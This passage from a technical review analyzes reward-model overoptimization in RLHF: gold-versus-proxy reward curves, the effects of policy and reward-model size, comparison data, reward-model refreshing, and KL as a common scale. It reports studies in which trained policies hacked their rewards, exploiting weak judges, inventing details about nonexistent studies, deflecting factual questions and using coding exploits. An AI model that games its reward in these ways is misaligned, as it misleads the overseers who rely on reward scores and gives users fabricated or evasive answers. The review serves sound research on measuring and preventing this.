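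Tan and colleagues rewarded correct answers and tested for correct answers, so their experiment has no separate proxy and gold reward. It measures how fast a policy learns but doesn't show when overoptimization begins. If an exploit is hard to learn, a larger policy might adopt it in fewer steps, for the same reason that it learns mathematics in fewer steps. But it might also learn the intended task quickly enough that the exploit has little advantage. Training on mathematics also reduced accuracy on logic puzzles in the larger models, particularly the 14-billion-parameter ones.

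### Measuring gold reward at several sizes

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one of the cleaner tests of policy size with a gold score. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using the same prompts, training judge and hyperparameters at every size. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses against written criteria during training. A panel of three stronger models from different companies provided the gold score, which counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed.

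Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint was rejected by the whole panel. This share of false gains started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points in each, although the larger policies reached higher gold scores.

The gold peaks came at different steps. The table's last column shows each peak step multiplied by the policy's size relative to the 7-billion-parameter model, assuming responses of equal length.

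| Policy | Step of highest gold score | Last checkpoint | Compute at highest score, in steps of the 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 475 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 450 | 400 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 400 | about 1,830 |

The gold score peaked in the fewest steps for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but with the least compute for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest policy had its highest gold score at its last checkpoint, so its true peak may come after step 400. The peaks were shallow. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward instead of the highest gold score lowered the gold score by at most 1.81% at any size. Noise could therefore easily move a peak by 50 steps, so the order of the two smaller policies isn't reliable.

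Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that small models aren't the only ones that exploit a weak judge. Their data also suggest that exploitation can be similarly severe even when its timing differs, because the share of false gains rose similarly in policies whose gold scores peaked up to 200 steps apart. A comparison by steps can't show whether those peaks would occur at the same KL.

In a second experiment, larger policies hacked less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favored refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model judged which responses were hacks and compared the quality of each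 policy's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Hacking rate, structure only | Hacking rate, with answer check | Change in quality, with answer check (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger policies had lower hacking rates under both rewards, though most of the drop came before 8 billion parameters. Size had a weaker effect on how much training changed quality. With the structure-only reward, training lowered the 2-billion-parameter policy's quality by 0.98 points and the 32-billion-parameter policy's by 0.64. The larger policy's loss was about a third smaller, while its hacking rate was less than half the smaller policy's. With the answer check, the change in quality showed no clear trend with size. A larger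 policy can have a lower final hacking rate partly because it behaved better before training, so comparing each policy with its own starting point is a better test of what training did.

The effect of size also depended on the algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate under DAPO fell from 67.2% to 45.5%. It stayed between 48% and 53% under GRPO, and at 67–68% under RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt. A study using only one of these algorithms could therefore have found a strong benefit from size or almost none.

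### Which comparisons hold within a model family

To find where gold reward peaks, the best-supported approach is to compare policies at equal KL when they come from one family and train against the same reward model with the same algorithm. The direct evidence is only one pair of policy sizes from 2022, though the two policies behaved similarly with both reward models. A team could use the KL at a small policy's peak as a first guess for a policy a few times larger, then measure gold reward frequently around that point. The guess may not hold over a hundredfold increase in size, because Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes.

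Comparing policies at equal steps can show only what happens when the same recipe runs for the same number of steps on a larger model, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. If the larger policy does better, it may have moved less from its starting point, started out better, or been less prone to the exploit. Reporting KL and the change in gold reward from step 0 helps separate these explanations. If the learning rate differs between sizes, the cumulative learning rate should be reported too, although no experiment here establishes that equal cumulative learning rates mean equal optimization at different sizes.

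Comparing policies at equal FLOPs helps in deciding which size to train on a fixed compute budget. It is the weakest basis for comparing resistance to overoptimization, because the larger policy gets fewer steps and may stop well before its peak.

Predicting large runs from small ones also requires measuring the large policy before training, as Deng and colleagues did to transfer their simulator to a larger policy.

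Comparisons between model families are much less reliable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on the same examples of coding exploits and testing them on new kinds. Both found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B used exploits in about 25% of cases, while the larger Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. This difference may come entirely from how the two families were trained, so it doesn't show that size reduces hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a smaller reward-hacking gap in more capable coding agents, but it compares finished models, so it has the same problem.

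## Comparing reward models of different sizes and data budgets

A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, usually lets a policy train for longer before gold reward falls. How much longer depends on the shape of the gold-reward curve. Gao and colleagues described this curve in 2022 with one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning.

### The two gold-reward formulas

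Both formulas give the gain in gold reward over the initial policy as a function of the root-KL distance d:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constant a sets how fast gold reward rises with d, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own fitted values, so a value of a fitted for best-of-n has no meaning in the other formula.

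Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak and the gold reward there are therefore

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = d_{\text{peak}}\left(a - b\left(\tfrac{a}{b} - 1\right)\right) = b\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

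The formulas also give the distance at which the policy's gold reward falls back to its initial value. This distance is twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n formula has been tested more rigorously than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing the full curves, though it also extrapolated well when they fitted it only to the early part of each run. Its known flaw is that its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. The published formula is therefore no use for comparing two runs that have barely left the initial policy.

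### What a larger reward model changes

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's parameter count while keeping its training data and the policy's size fixed. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. They attribute b mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, so a smaller b would mean that larger proxies make fewer bad errors on unfamiliar responses.

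The peak distance is an exponential function of a/b, so a small change in b changes it a lot. As an invented example, suppose a is 1 for two reward models, and b is 0.333 for the smaller and 0.286 for the larger. This 14% decrease in b raises a/b from 3 to 3.5. The rows with step counts assume that d grows linearly with steps and reaches the smaller model's peak at step 200.

| | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
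|---|---|---|
| Peak distance d | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| KL at the peak | 55 nats | 148 nats |
| Step at the peak | 200 | 330 |
| Gold gain at step 200 | 2.46 | 3.17 |
| Gold gain at step 330 | 2.03 | 3.48 |

The larger model peaks at 2.7 times the KL but after only 65% more steps. A team that kept the stopping point of step 200 after switching to the larger model would lose 9% of the available gain. Running the smaller model to step 330 would lose 18%.

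Because of the same sensitivity, small fitting errors can move the predicted peak a lot. If the true a/b is 3 and the fitted b is 5% too low, the predicted peak is 17% too late in steps and 37% too high in nats. The formula is safer for predicting which reward model will peak later than for choosing an exact stopping step.

### Where the conversion to steps fails

The 65% figure requires d to keep growing at a constant rate, which it doesn't do under a KL penalty strong enough to level it off. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measured this kind of leveling off in one behavior. The experiment raised a reward model's payments for two kinds of formatting, trained for 400 steps at three penalty strengths, and compared the results with runs on the unedited reward model. The amount of extra formatting followed

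$$\Delta s(t) = A\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}),$$

where A is the final level and τ sets how long the policy takes to approach it. The initial rate of change was about the same at every penalty strength. With a stronger penalty, the change leveled off sooner and at a lower level. Doubling the penalty cut A by about 27% and τ by about 37%, whereas both would have halved if the explicit penalty were the only thing holding the policy back. The paper's conjecture is that the optimization itself acts like a small additional KL penalty. If so, even an unpenalized run may eventually level off.

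The experiment tracked formatting, not d, but the conversion could fail badly if d followed the same curve. If d leveled off at 13 in the example above, the larger model's peak would come 3.3 times as late as the smaller model's, instead of 1.65 times. If d leveled off at 12, the run would never reach the larger model's peak, and gold reward would be highest at the end of training. Learning-rate decay can have a similar effect, because later steps move the policy less.

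The two reward models may also move the policy at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to most of a policy's responses, training raises the reward slowly, however accurate the scores are. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly, and a reward model that works well with one policy can work poorly with another. Suppose the larger model in the example moves the policy at two-thirds of the speed. Its peak would then come at step 495, but 100 of the 295 extra steps would be needed only because the policy takes longer to reach the distance at which gold reward peaked with the smaller model. Plotting gold reward against d as well as steps shows whether a reward model tolerates more optimization or just applies it more slowly.

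### Size is a rough guide to robustness

Larger reward models were also more robust in other experiments with otherwise similar training recipes. In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. The team trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust, but the policies grew along with them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that weaker judges were hacked faster within one model family.

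A stronger judge may also remove the upward trend in exploitation instead of delaying it. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in place of GPT-4o-mini. The share of newly credited criteria that the reference panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, whereas with GPT-4o-mini it had started near 39% and climbed. On science questions, the share with GPT-OSS-120B stayed between 19% and 28%. The policy could still benefit from the stronger judge's errors, but the proxy and gold scores rose together, so there is no later onset to compare with the one under GPT-4o-mini.

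Parameter count is a poor guide to how well reward models from different families resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit common weaknesses. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model from another family on most types of exploit. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the exploit consisted of removing expressions of uncertainty. The test pairs were fixed, whereas training would push a policy toward whichever weakness raised its reward most, so a reward model with a good average may still be easy to exploit in training.

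Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. Their results weakly supported this. If this holds, held-out loss would be a better guide than parameter count to which of two reward models will withstand more optimization, at least when both losses come from the same test set.

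### How many comparisons a reward model needs

For every size of reward model that Gao and colleagues tested, training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over guessing. Above that threshold, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially less data to cross the threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so the threshold may be specific to this setup. The constants a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and the team did not find a simple formula for them.

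Small datasets also mean few optimizer steps, so too little training, rather than too little data, might explain the threshold. To check, the team compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons with four passes over the same 2,000 and one pass over 8,000. Chance-level loss is 0.693.

| Reward-model training | Comparisons processed | Different comparisons | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.686 |
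| Four passes over 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.684 |
| One pass over 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.655 |

Extra passes over the same data made no difference to the gold score after optimization, while four times as much data raised it substantially. Training steps are therefore a poor measure of how much a reward model has learned about people's preferences, at least near this threshold. Reward models are best compared when they have been trained on the same number of different comparisons.

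### The square-root-log law

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain in gold reward over the initial policy is at most

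$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, K, comes from the policy. A policy chosen without information about the rewards gets the average reward, and moving K nats away from it can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can at most pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

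Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger KL budget can't raise the ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near ln(pM). Multiplying M by ten raises the recommended budget by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for any p. The table uses p = 0.1.

| Comparisons | Suggested budget, ln(pM) | Budget in the guaranteed version | Approximate ceiling on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 nats | 1.5 nats | 3.0σ |
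| 10,000 | 6.9 nats | 2.6 nats | 3.7σ |
| 100,000 | 9.2 nats | 3.8 nats | 4.3σ |

The third column comes from a weaker result in the other direction. In the proof, comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking. A policy is then guaranteed a gain that follows the same formula, up to a constant, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the data term. This term grows by only 1.15 nats when the data increase tenfold, so the true increase in this model is between 1.15 and 2.3 nats. The differences between budgets are more useful than the absolute budgets, since nobody can measure p for a real dataset.

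To test the law, the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They also tried policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses by proxy reward to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

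For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from the square root, though it favored the square root for the larger proxies. When the team replaced the perfect labels with noisy ones, a third of which were wrong, the fits were slightly looser but had the same shape. In this setup, it is therefore well established that each tenfold increase in data brings a small and roughly constant improvement, but less certain that the square root is exactly right.

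These experiments measured the peak's height. The claim that ten times the data supports 2.3 more nats is about the peak's position and comes from the theory. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so another 300,000 comparisons on the same prompts might help less than 300,000 on new ones.

### Which result applies to a training run

Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n experiments up to about 8 nats of KL but did not train a policy. Even with p = 1, the suggested budget for 300,000 comparisons is only 12.6 nats. Reinforcement learning typically uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a PPO run may pass 12.6 nats long before its gold reward peaks. Stopping the run at that budget could forgo most of the available improvement.

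The ceiling would still apply to a trained policy if its rewards behaved as the model assumes. But the ceiling only rises or stays flat as K grows, whereas the formulas from 2022 also describe the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues trained policies with PPO, so their formula is better for estimating where gold reward will start to fall in a reinforcement-learning run. It covers reward-model size well but data poorly. The newer law covers data well, but only for methods that choose among responses the initial policy already produces.

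If the 2.3-nat rule carried over to training, the extra data would add very few steps. Going from 6.9 to 9.2 nats raises d by 15%, which adds 15% to the step count if d grows linearly with steps. At 55 nats, the same 2.3 nats would add only 2%. By contrast, a modest change in b moved the peak by 65% in the example above. No experiment has yet tested how the peak step in a PPO run moves when only the number of comparisons changes tenfold.

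### Refreshing the reward model

Everything so far assumes a fixed reward model. Many developers instead collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model during the run. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports doing this about once a week. After each update, the policy is still as far from its starting point as before, but it has not yet been optimized against the new reward model. A single step count for the whole run therefore mixes up how far the policy has moved with how much it has been optimized against the current reward model.

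Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round covers d/k, and the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k.$$

Refreshing therefore adds b d ln k to the final gold reward. For reward models of the smaller size in the earlier example, a policy that stops at d = 7.4 gains 2.46 in gold reward with one reward model, 4.17 with two and 5.88 with four. Refreshing also delays the peak. Each round could run to its own peak at step 200, so four rounds would move the final peak to step 800.

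These gains look implausibly large, and the derivation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that a and b are the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as robust on the policy's latest responses as the original was on the policy's first responses. It also assumes that the distances add, which requires the policy to keep moving in one direction. Because the formula has infinite slope at d = 0, the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds become shorter. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but did not test what that number is.

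### Four rounds in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each, mostly against 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial policy each round kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

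The best version trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first, so its advantage reflects both newer data and more of it. Training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, which keeps the amount of data constant, also improved greatly on the first round. Comparisons of the policy's current responses therefore seem to help even without more data, presumably because they include exploits the policy has just found.

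The policy's starting point in each round mattered even more. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is the case the b d ln k formula describes, gave the worst results. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its responses, which leaves later training with few different responses to learn from. Starting from a blend of the previous round's policy and the policy that round began with worked better, but the most badly overoptimized runs still did not recover.

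This shows that a new reward model doesn't erase the effects of the old one. It doesn't refute the formula, because the policy went well past its first peak before the reward model changed, and the formula's benefit comes from refreshing before overoptimization begins. Total steps can also be misleading. Both the restarted and the continued policies had used 24,000 training steps by the end, but the restarted policy was only 6,000 steps from the initial policy.

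### Updating the reward model continuously

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several update schedules, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and simulated human choices. One version trained the reward model once, another retrained both models from scratch every 25,600 choices, and others updated both models after every 64. The best of the continuously updated versions, which collected choices between responses for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match 200,000 collected in advance. The square-root-log law doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the pairs are fixed before anyone knows the rewards. The number of choices alone can evidently understate the value of well-chosen data by a factor of ten.

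Frequent updates alone did not keep training stable. Earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Two runs with the same refresh schedule could therefore differ greatly in how many steps they can train for without collapsing.

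Retraining can even strengthen the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy helps determine the next reward model's training data, but standard training ignores this influence. The policy can then settle on poor responses that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those responses can reinforce the mistake. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. In the 2022 formula, b would then rise from round to round instead of staying constant. They propose penalizing policy changes that would push the next reward model toward overrating the policy's responses.

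Some methods adapt the reward model without new human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses only the original comparisons to correct the reward model for the shift in the policy's responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates a small part of it at every training step. The reward model learns from the responses it already scores highest and lowest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences from 72.3% to 78.6%.

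After the same number of training episodes, the policy with the updated reward model had also moved further in KL than the one with a fixed reward model. Measured by KL, it had been optimized more, yet it gave better responses. A KL limit taken from the fixed run might therefore have stopped the updated run too early. Huang and colleagues did not track a gold score during training, so we can't tell from their results whether the updates delayed the peak or only made it higher.

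## Choosing a common scale and reporting the comparison

No single unit works for every comparison between training runs, so the choice should depend on which settings differ. A good dose, as defined earlier, would put runs trained against the same proxy at the same point on the gold-reward curve, give equal values to runs that reach the same policy, and be measurable without the gold reward. None of the six candidates in the table meets all three requirements.

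| Scale | Usable across changes in | Unreliable or untested across changes in | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, with the learning rate retuned for each batch size | Batch size, below the critical size | Learning rate alone, policy size, reward model, method | Episodes used for updates |
| Cumulative learning rate | Learning rate, at a fixed batch size | Batch size, policy size, reward model, method | Learning rate at every update |
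| KL or d from the initial policy | Learning rate, batch size, modest changes in policy size | Reward model, method | Both policies' log-probabilities for the trained policy's responses |
| Proxy-reward gain | Learning rate, batch size, and partly method | Reward model, KL penalty | Proxy scores of the initial and trained policies on the same prompts |
| Compute divided by the sigmoid midpoint | None reliably | Any setting that changes the ceiling or the distance moved | A reward curve long enough to fit |
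| Fraction of the way to onset | Any setting, but only by construction | Runs that never reach onset | Gold reward or exploit labels until onset |

Episodes and the cumulative learning rate are already in the logs, so they easily meet the third requirement. The evidence that they meet the first requirement is indirect. Accuracy curves from different batch sizes lined up when plotted against episodes, and the timing of collapse lined up when measured by cumulative learning rate, but neither experiment measured when gold reward peaks. No experiment described here has tested KL or proxy gain across batch sizes with a gold score either. The argument for using them across batch sizes is that they measure the effect of training on the policy, whatever settings produced it.

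Compute divided by the midpoint tracks a run's progress toward its own reward ceiling, not how far the policy has moved. The scale also has little support early in training, because Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits, which is about 59% of the way to the midpoint in the standard recipe.

### The case for and against KL

KL has the best record for comparing runs that use the same optimization method. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends in gold reward when they plotted it against d, and gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for their two policy sizes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics, with hyperparameters from mild to aggressive, and measured how much safety and helpfulness they lost. Both scores fell as KL per token grew. Larger models kept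 higher scores, so equal KL didn't mean equal damage across sizes. This experiment measured forgetting rather than overoptimization, and the two may depend on KL differently.

The main objection to using KL as the common scale is that a policy can move far from the initial policy without exploiting the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three responses, all worthless, that are equally likely under the initial policy. The proxy gives the second response a reward of 1 and the others 0. A policy that chooses the responses with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL of 0.280 nats and an average proxy reward of 0.15, which is lower than the initial policy's 0.33. Another policy, with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a KL of 0.013 nats and an average proxy reward of 0.40. The first policy's KL is about 21 times as large, but only the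 second policy exploits the proxy more than the initial policy does.

KL can still limit how much exploitation is possible. If the proxy's errors on individual responses all lie within a range of width M, moving to a given KL can change the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}}.$$

The limit is a tenth of M at 0.02 nats and equals M at 2 nats. Since the average error can never exceed M anyway, the guarantee is useless beyond 2 nats, and reinforcement-learning runs often go far beyond that.

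It is also unclear whether KL can serve as a common scale for runs with different penalty strengths. Lambert writes that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in the penalty experiments described earlier. A team that changes the penalty should therefore check gold reward at matched KL before using KL to compare the runs.

Two runs can also report different KL values because they define KL differently. Some programs replace the reference policy during training, and *What Broke & Why* warns that this changes what KL means. Suppose a policy moves in a straight line and reaches 9 nats at step 200 and 36 nats at step 400. If the program resets the reference at step 200, the logged KL at step 400 will be 9 nats, because it covers only the movement since the reset. Always measuring KL from the initial policy avoids this, even if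 the training penalty uses a newer reference.

KL per response also depends on response length. A policy with an average KL of 0.05 nats per token has a KL per response of 10 nats if its responses average 200 tokens, and 40 nats if they average 800. A paper that reports KL per token can't be compared with one that reports KL per response unless the first also gives its average response length.

### The case for and against proxy-reward gain

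The gain in proxy reward measures success at the objective that training optimized, so drift unrelated to reward doesn't raise it. It also takes little compute to measure. Its main weakness is that a reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any preference between responses, and multiplying every score by 10 makes the gain look ten times as large.

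Gao and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting the initial policy's average score. They set the unit by rescaling each proxy until its predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible. After this kind of calibration, a difference of 1 between two responses' scores means the proxy predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used standard deviations instead. They scored one shared pool of responses with every proxy and gold model, then expressed each model's scores in standard deviations from its average on that pool. This lets them compare the gains in proxy and gold reward directly with what they call the capture index,

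$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

An index of 0 means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, 1 means it didn't rise at all, and above 1 means it fell. The team calculated the index only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a smaller gain makes the ratio unstable. The size of a standard deviation still depends on the pool of responses, so a team that standardizes on less varied responses will report larger gains for the same policy.

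Even after standardization, equal gains against two reward models can come from very different behavior. Wang and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policies for 600 steps against one of two reward models, with the same learning rate and KL penalty. The final capture indices were almost identical, at 0.41 and 0.43. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, policies trained against the first reward model invented details 97% of the time, compared with 17% for those trained against the second. The second group had learned to deflect instead, and left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A measure of dose can at best show how much optimization pressure training applied, so a comparison also needs to describe what the policies learned to do.

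### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning barely overlap in KL. Best-of-n with 256 responses uses at most 4.5 nats, while Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs reached 64 nats, which would take best-of-n about 10²⁸ responses per prompt. The best-of-n formula gives only an upper bound on KL. If a policy almost always gives the same answer, choosing the best of 256 changes almost nothing, and the true KL is close to zero.

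The large difference in KL between PPO and best-of-n isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so best-of-n can't beat it at the same KL. If PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, the extra KL wasn't necessary. The policy-tilting experiments by Aouad and colleagues fit this view. They approximated the ideal policy, and peak gold reward followed the square-root-log law about as closely as under best-of-n.

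Using proxy gain as the common scale brings reinforcement learning and best-of-n closer together, but the two still differ in gold reward at the same proxy gain. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs more proxy gain than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward. A comparison at a small proxy gain would therefore favor best-of-n, while a comparison of peak gold rewards would favor reinforcement learning.

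Wang and colleagues asked whether a policy exploits a reward model more when both come from the same model family, and whether reinforcement learning makes this worse. This question is narrower and depends less on the choice of scale. They estimated each run's capture index at 4 nats, interpolating between checkpoints in d, and subtracted the average for different-family pairs from the average for same-family pairs. The difference was 0.002 for reinforcement learning and −0.030 for best-of-n, with no sign that reinforcement learning amplifies a family effect.

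Each subtraction compares runs that used the same method, so an error in KL that affects both kinds of pair equally should mostly cancel. It might not cancel if the raw capture indices of the two methods were compared directly at 4 nats. The reinforcement-learning difference stayed within about 0.02 of zero up to 64 nats, so the choice of 4 nats matters little. But the confidence interval at 4 nats ran from −0.10 to 0.10, so a modest effect is still possible.

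### Dividing by the observed onset

A team could instead divide each run's dose by its dose at onset. A run that peaks at step 300 and one that peaks at step 30 would then both have an onset of 1. The onsets would match in any unit, even one unrelated to optimization pressure, so the match isn't evidence that the unit is good. The scale also hides the tenfold difference in onset, which may be the most important result. It is undefined for a run that stops before onset, and finding the onset requires gold reward or exploit labels.

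The rescaled curves can still differ in shape. In the 2022 formulas, gold reward at twice the peak distance has fallen back to its starting value under best-of-n, while under reinforcement learning it keeps about 61% of its peak gain. Rescaling does not force the curves to agree after the peak, so this is a real difference in how quickly gold reward falls under the two methods.

A team can also avoid the circularity by predicting the onset of new runs. It can estimate the median onset from several runs and divide a new run's dose by that estimate. The new run's onset may then be 0.7 or 1.6 rather than the predicted 1, so the prediction can fail.

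### Rescaled measures of performance

Researchers who study games have a similar problem with reward, because equal increases in score don't represent equal amounts of learning. In the space shooter StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

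Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the minimum compute that any model in a family needs to reach the same score. If the cheapest way to average 10 points takes 100 units of compute and the cheapest way to average 15 takes 130, these are the intrinsic values of the two scores. The most efficient models then lie on a straight line by definition. The useful finding was that the rest of the learning curves became regular too, following

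$$\frac{1}{I^{\,s}} = \left(\frac{k_1}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{k_2}{E}\right)^{q}.$$

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term is the limit set by a small model, and the second is the limit set by too little experience. The constants depend on good tuning, especially of the learning rate. Hilton and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width.

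Intrinsic performance doesn't depend on the units of reward, but it measures how well a policy performs rather than how much optimization was applied to it. Two policies with the same score have the same intrinsic performance even if one used ten times the compute. A pretrained language model could have high intrinsic performance before any reinforcement learning. Intrinsic performance also can't predict the score a larger run will reach, because converting compute into a score requires models that have already reached that score.

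Zheng, Lyle and colleagues solved the prediction problem with Elo ratings in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). They tested every agent on the same 1,024 instances of a game and treated each instance as a match won by the agent with the higher score. They converted the win rates into ratings and set a random agent's rating to zero. In StarPilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, which corresponds to winning 80% of matches against an agent with a tenth of the compute.

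Zheng and colleagues fitted this trend to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At 10¹⁸, its predictions for StarPilot and the survival game Craftax were off by about 6 percentage points in win rate. At 10¹⁹ they were about 11 points too high. The average score extrapolated much worse in both games, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller runs well. But an Elo rating is relative to the agents in the comparison, so it doesn't show how well any of them does the task.

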